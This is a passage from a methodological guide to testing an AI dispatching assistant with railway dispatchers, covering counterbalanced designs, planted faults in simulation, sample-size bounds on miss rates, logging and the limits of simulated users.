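Students are easier to recruit than dispatchers and can test whether the software works and the text is legible. But they lack the knowledge of trains and lines needed to recognise bad advice, so testing them cannot show whether dispatchers would recognise it. Van Lankveld and colleagues considered using students to enlarge their sample but judged it nearly untenable because the students would first need part of a traffic controller's education. They thought controllers from other regions were a serious option, although those controllers would have less experience of the area.

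Testing is easier on railways that already train staff on simulators, because researchers could add a session to an existing course. RSSB's *Simulators*, from Britain's rail safety and standards body, says that signallers at larger locations now have to take advanced training that uses simulators. Researchers would have to keep the results out of participants' personnel files, or participants would behave as they do in an examination.

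Participants also need enough practice with the assistant. Asiala and colleagues warn that, until people have mastered a complicated game, differences in basic competence can hide the effect researchers want to measure. It is safer to train each dispatcher to a standard than for a fixed time. For instance, a dispatcher could start the test after handling three practice conflicts in a row without asking for help with the screen. The AI should make at least one mistake during practice, so that nobody assumes it is perfect, but not the same kind of mistake as in the test.

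It also helps to change only one thing at a time. *Testing Changes in the Railway System Through Gaming Simulation* (Lo, van den Hoogen and Meijer) notes that changing parts of a simulated railway can affect operators' mental models, their internal picture of how the system works, and so threaten the validity of the result. If dispatchers get an AI assistant, an unfamiliar line and a new timetable at once, researchers cannot tell which one caused a mistake.

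### Three conditions on the same scenarios

The testers compare the dispatcher alone, the AI alone and both together on the same scenarios. When the AI works alone, the software carries out every recommendation automatically. Dispatchers working alone use the new screen without the AI's advice.

Testers should report results for each kind of scenario separately, because the mix of scenarios can determine which condition looks best. The figures in this invented example are correct decisions per 100 conflicts.

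| Scenarios | Dispatcher alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 82 | 94 | 92 |
| Rare | 74 | 80 | 84 |
| Outside the AI's training | 70 | 45 | 58 |
| Average with equal weights | 75 | 73 | 78 |
| Average if 90% are routine, 9% rare and 1% outside training | 81 | 92 | 91 |

The team does better on average with equal weights, but the AI alone does slightly better with weights that reflect daily traffic. Neither average shows that dispatchers do worse with the AI's advice than without it when traffic is unlike the AI's training data. A railway with these results might switch the advice off in such traffic, if it can detect it reliably.

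### Why the order matters

Comparing each dispatcher with and without the AI controls for differences between people, but people also improve with practice. In the Lincoln study, the two acting signallers repeated the same quiet 15 minutes, and their workload scores fell from 24 to 20 and from 48 to 39 on a scale of 100. If everyone in a study used the AI second, practice alone could produce a drop of that size.

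Counterbalancing means varying the order so that practice helps both conditions equally. A dispatcher should not see the same disruption twice, so the testers need two sets of scenarios of similar difficulty and four groups of dispatchers.

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A, alone | Set B, with the AI |
| 2 | Set B, alone | Set A, with the AI |
| 3 | Set A, with the AI | Set B, alone |
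| 4 | Set B, with the AI | Set A, alone |

Each set then appears equally often in each condition and each position. Order can still affect the results. A dispatcher who starts with the AI may learn a trick from it and use it in the afternoon when working without the AI, which would make the AI look less helpful than it was. The testers can check for this by comparing only the first sessions across groups, although this is less precise.

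The testbed should also vary when the faults occur. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe research in which people's trust fell quickly when an AI became less accurate and recovered only partly when its accuracy returned. A dispatcher who catches a glaring error in the first ten minutes may check everything afterwards.

### Planting faults

A good assistant may make so few mistakes that a normal session contains none, so the testers have to introduce some deliberately. They can do this at different points between the traffic and the dispatcher.

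| Planted fault | What the testers change | What the dispatcher could notice | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible wrong advice | The recommendation | A driver has reported a weak locomotive | Reject the advice in time |
| Stale data | One train's reported position, which freezes for three minutes | A signaller mentions that the train has just passed | Distrust advice about that train and find out where it is |
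| Missing advice | The warning about one conflict, which never appears | Two trains are heading for the same platform | Resolve the conflict unaided |
| Sudden handover | The program, which stops halfway through a plan | An alarm, and routes set for only some of the trains | Establish where the trains are, then finish or cancel the plan |

Plausible wrong advice has to look right to a dispatcher who lacks one particular fact. Before the study, the testers can show each wrong recommendation, without that fact, to a few dispatchers who will not take part. If most of them would reject it, the advice is too easy to recognize as wrong. The participants must receive the fact, because otherwise they could reject the advice only by luck.

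*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) shows how to vary an AI's mistakes systematically. In three experiments, people judged an AI that highlighted persons in moving images. The researchers varied how often the AI was wrong and whether it missed someone or raised a false alarm. They also consider how plausible a mistake is to a human, since missing a person who is hard to see is more understandable than missing one in plain view. A dispatching study should likewise include both wrong advice to hold a train and wrong advice to let one go.

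Each scenario with a wrong recommendation also needs a matching scenario in which the same train approaches the same loop with a healthy locomotive and the recommendation is correct. A dispatcher who rejects all advice will catch every planted error, and only the matching scenarios will show that they also reject good advice.

**Stale data** means that the program's information may not match the actual traffic. Mussi and colleagues describe a standard mathematical model of this mismatch, the partially observable Markov decision process. The traffic has a true state *s*, but the program receives only an observation *o*, with a probability *O*(*o* | *s*, *a*) that depends on the state and on the last action *a*. The testers introduce the fault by changing *O* without changing the trains' movements. A train at 80 kilometres per hour covers four kilometres during a three-minute freeze, so the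 program may plan for a junction that the train has already passed.

**Missing advice** is hard to notice because dispatchers also receive no advice when there is no conflict. Testers should present the same conflicts in the dispatcher-alone condition and compare how often dispatchers find them. If dispatchers find 95 per cent alone but 75 per cent when an assistant that usually warns them gives no warning, the 20-point drop is probably due to waiting for a warning.

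**Sudden handover** matters most under supervised automation. The testers should stop the program once in light traffic and once in heavy traffic, because a dispatcher who has had little to do for an hour may need longer to take over than one who was already busy. They can ask the dispatcher to name the next three conflicts and record how long a correct answer takes.

Choosing how many faults to plant is difficult because a realistic error rate requires a long test. If 5 of 20 recommendations are wrong, dispatchers soon learn to expect trouble and watch more closely than they would at work. Hiding 5 errors among 100 recommendations is more realistic, but at one recommendation every six minutes, the test takes ten hours per dispatcher. A shorter test probably makes dispatchers look more alert than they would be in service, and testers should say so when they report the results. Testers should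 plant faults only in simulations, never in live traffic. They should tell participants beforehand that the simulated equipment can fail, and afterwards which failures were planted.

Testers can try much of this before the algorithm exists. Asiala and colleagues mention researchers who had a person secretly play the AI's part because their unmodified cooking game could not be connected to an AI. A dispatcher could secretly play a planned assistant in the same way, sending prepared advice to the participant's screen. This tests the screen and the faults, but not the algorithm's quality.

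### How many dispatchers are enough?

If 12 dispatchers face 5 planted faults each and catch all 60, the 95 per cent upper bound on their miss rate is still about 5 per cent. This is because, if the true miss rate is *p* and the answers are independent, the chance of no misses is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/60. A single miss would raise the bound to nearly 8 per cent.

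One successful demonstration proves little. By the same calculation, if one dispatcher catches one fault, the upper bound on the miss rate is 95 per cent.

Sixty answers from 12 people are not independent, because a careful dispatcher tends to catch all the faults and a tired one may miss several. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective sample = number of answers ÷ [1 + (faults per person − 1) × correlation]

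With an assumed correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The 60 answers are then equivalent to about 33 independent ones, and the bound rises to 3/33, or about 9 per cent.

| Design, with every fault caught | Answers | Effective sample | Upper bound on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 dispatchers, 5 faults each | 60 | 33 | 9% |
| 12 dispatchers, 10 faults each | 120 | 43 | 7% |
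| 24 dispatchers, 5 faults each | 120 | 67 | 4.5% |

Doubling the number of dispatchers helps much more than doubling the number of faults. Twelve dispatchers can supply at most 12 ÷ 0.2 = 60 effective answers, however many faults they face.

The correlation is an assumption, and researchers cannot estimate it from a study in which nobody misses anything. If it were 0.5, the effective sample for the original 60 answers would be 20 and the bound would be 15 per cent, so researchers should report the bound for several correlations. The bound also applies only to faults like the ones they planted. Dispatchers who detect every frozen train position may still miss false reports of a blocked line.

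These numbers also affect the choice of simulator. If a budget pays for either 24 dispatchers in a simple simulator or 6 in a very realistic one, and each dispatcher faces five faults, the bounds are 4.5 and 18 per cent respectively. The simple simulator is the better buy if it includes the calls and the time pressure. Without them, the estimate would be just as precise but would describe a different job from the dispatcher's.

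### Logs and replay

The testbed should record everything needed to reconstruct a session: the state of the traffic, what the program received, what the dispatcher could see, each recommendation with its time, every click and call, the software version and the random seed. Asiala and colleagues also want a testbed to distinguish the sender and the intended recipient of each message. Researchers can then tell whether the dispatcher never heard about the locomotive or heard and did not act.

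With such a log, researchers can restart the simulation just before a decision and let the other train go first. Liebhold made this possible in the Aachen railway laboratory, where the software can reload the same prepared disturbances for a different dispatching method. Because a replay simulates the trains but not the dispatcher's later decisions, researchers should compare only a short period or state what they assume about those decisions.

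Logs rarely show why someone made a choice. Van den Hoogen, Lo and Meijer, in *The Debriefing of Research Games*, recommend that the discussion after a session cover five topics: further qualitative data, internal validity, external validity, reliability and a plan for action. For example, the researchers might ask whether the dispatcher rejected the advice because of the locomotive or because of something odd in the simulator, and whether the dispatcher would make the same choice at work or if the session were repeated tomorrow.

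### Open or proprietary data

Open scenarios let other researchers check a result and compare their own programs. They also let developers tune a program to the test, and they may end up in the training data of later AI models. Real operating data are harder to game and contain the errors that matter in service, but outsiders cannot check the results, and recordings of calls contain personal information about staff.

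The best solution is probably to use both. The railway can publish the simulator, the scoring code and a set of practice scenarios with altered train numbers and times. An independent host, such as a university, holds back a second set based on real disruptions and runs the final test. After the study, the host publishes those scenarios and prepares new ones for the next assistant. Participants' logs can also be published if the dispatchers agree and the researchers replace voice recordings with edited transcripts.

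### Short studies and long ones

Only a long study can show loss of skill. Kargarnovin and colleagues call for long studies in real workplaces because teamwork with an AI changes over time.

Such a study needs many dispatchers. Suppose researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 7 right decisions in 100, and the changes in individual dispatchers' scores over six months have a standard deviation of 10. By the standard formula, they would need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² ÷ 7², or about 32 dispatchers with the AI and 32 without. Few control centres could supply that many, so several railways would have to take part. If dispatchers already return to a simulator for regular training, researchers could test their skills there.

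Software updates complicate long studies. Kargarnovin and colleagues cite experiments in which a more accurate version of an AI system made the team worse because people could no longer predict its mistakes. For example, an old version might be right in 80 of 100 conflicts, and dispatchers who know its weak points might correct 15 of its 20 mistakes, for a total of 95 correct decisions. If a new version is right in 90 but fails in situations where dispatchers don't expect it to, and they correct only 2 of its 10 mistakes, the total falls to 92. A short study should therefore use one fixed version. In a long study, researchers should repeat part of the fault test after each major update.

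### Can simulated users replace dispatchers?

Dispatchers' time is expensive, so researchers may want to use simulated dispatchers instead. The simplest kind follows a fixed rule, such as "accept every recommendation and spend two minutes on each call". Even this crude model might have exposed the problem with ADA-PMB's separate window before a dispatcher used it, because the model would run out of time when several urgent recommendations arrived together.

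Language models can imitate people in more detail. *VirtLab* (2025) describes a system in which they play a transporter, a medic and an engineer in a search-and-rescue task that human teams had already done. The simulated members expressed more fear and anxiety than the real ones and consistently rated themselves and their teams lower. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025), which describes the same system, reports that the developers based the simulated members on the average traits of the human participants. Simulations built on averages leave out the unusually trusting or distracted people who are most likely to miss a fault.

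Newer models may imitate people better, but running more simulations does not solve the problem. If all the simulated dispatchers come from one model, their answers are correlated, like repeated answers from one participant. With a correlation of 0.2, 10,000 answers provide about as much information as 5 independent ones, and that information is about the model rather than human dispatchers.

Simulated users can find software errors, unclear instructions and scenarios that are too easy. They can also play the drivers and neighbouring dispatchers if someone checks what they say. They can't replace real dispatchers when researchers measure missed faults, workload or loss of skill. To justify relying on simulated users for more, researchers would have to use them to predict the results of a new study with dispatchers, and publish the prediction before the study begins.

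### A sample study

This specification is for an assistant that recommends the order and route of trains on one regional network with a working interlocking. The numerical limits are examples.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the assistant, dispatchers decide no worse than alone, and they reject wrong advice when they have the information to recognise it |
| Participants | 24 working dispatchers from the region, six in each of the four counterbalanced groups, plus four others for a pilot |
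| Time | Two days each: three hours of training to a fixed standard, then two two-hour sessions alone and two with the AI |
| Simulator | The dispatchers' own network and timetable in real time, the new screen in all sessions, and staff who play signallers and drivers by telephone |
| Scenarios | Two hidden sets of 40 conflicts, each with 28 routine, 8 rare and 4 outside the AI's training |
| Conditions | Dispatcher alone, AI alone and both together on both sets, with one fixed software version |
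| Planted faults | Five per dispatcher in the AI sessions: two plausible wrong recommendations, one case of stale data, one missing warning and one sudden handover, in varying positions, with correct twins for the wrong advice |
| Main measures | Quality of decisions by type of scenario, wrong advice accepted, right advice rejected, and time to notice stale data and recover from the handover |
| Supporting measures | Workload every ten minutes, questions about the traffic after each session, and a debriefing |
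| Precision | If dispatchers catch all 120 faults, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 4.5% at a correlation of 0.2. For the 48 wrong recommendations alone, it is about 7.5% |
| Limits set in advance | Dispatchers accept no more than 3 of the 48 wrong recommendations, and do no worse with the AI than alone in rare scenarios or outside its training, within a margin fixed beforehand |
| Check of the testbed | Before the main study, the pilot group uses the old separate window. If they follow most advice at the busiest moments, the testers make the scenarios harder |
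| Records | Complete logs for replay, with scenarios, scoring code and anonymised results published afterwards, whatever the outcome |
| Outside the claim | Loss of skill, degraded operation and other regions, each of which needs its own study |
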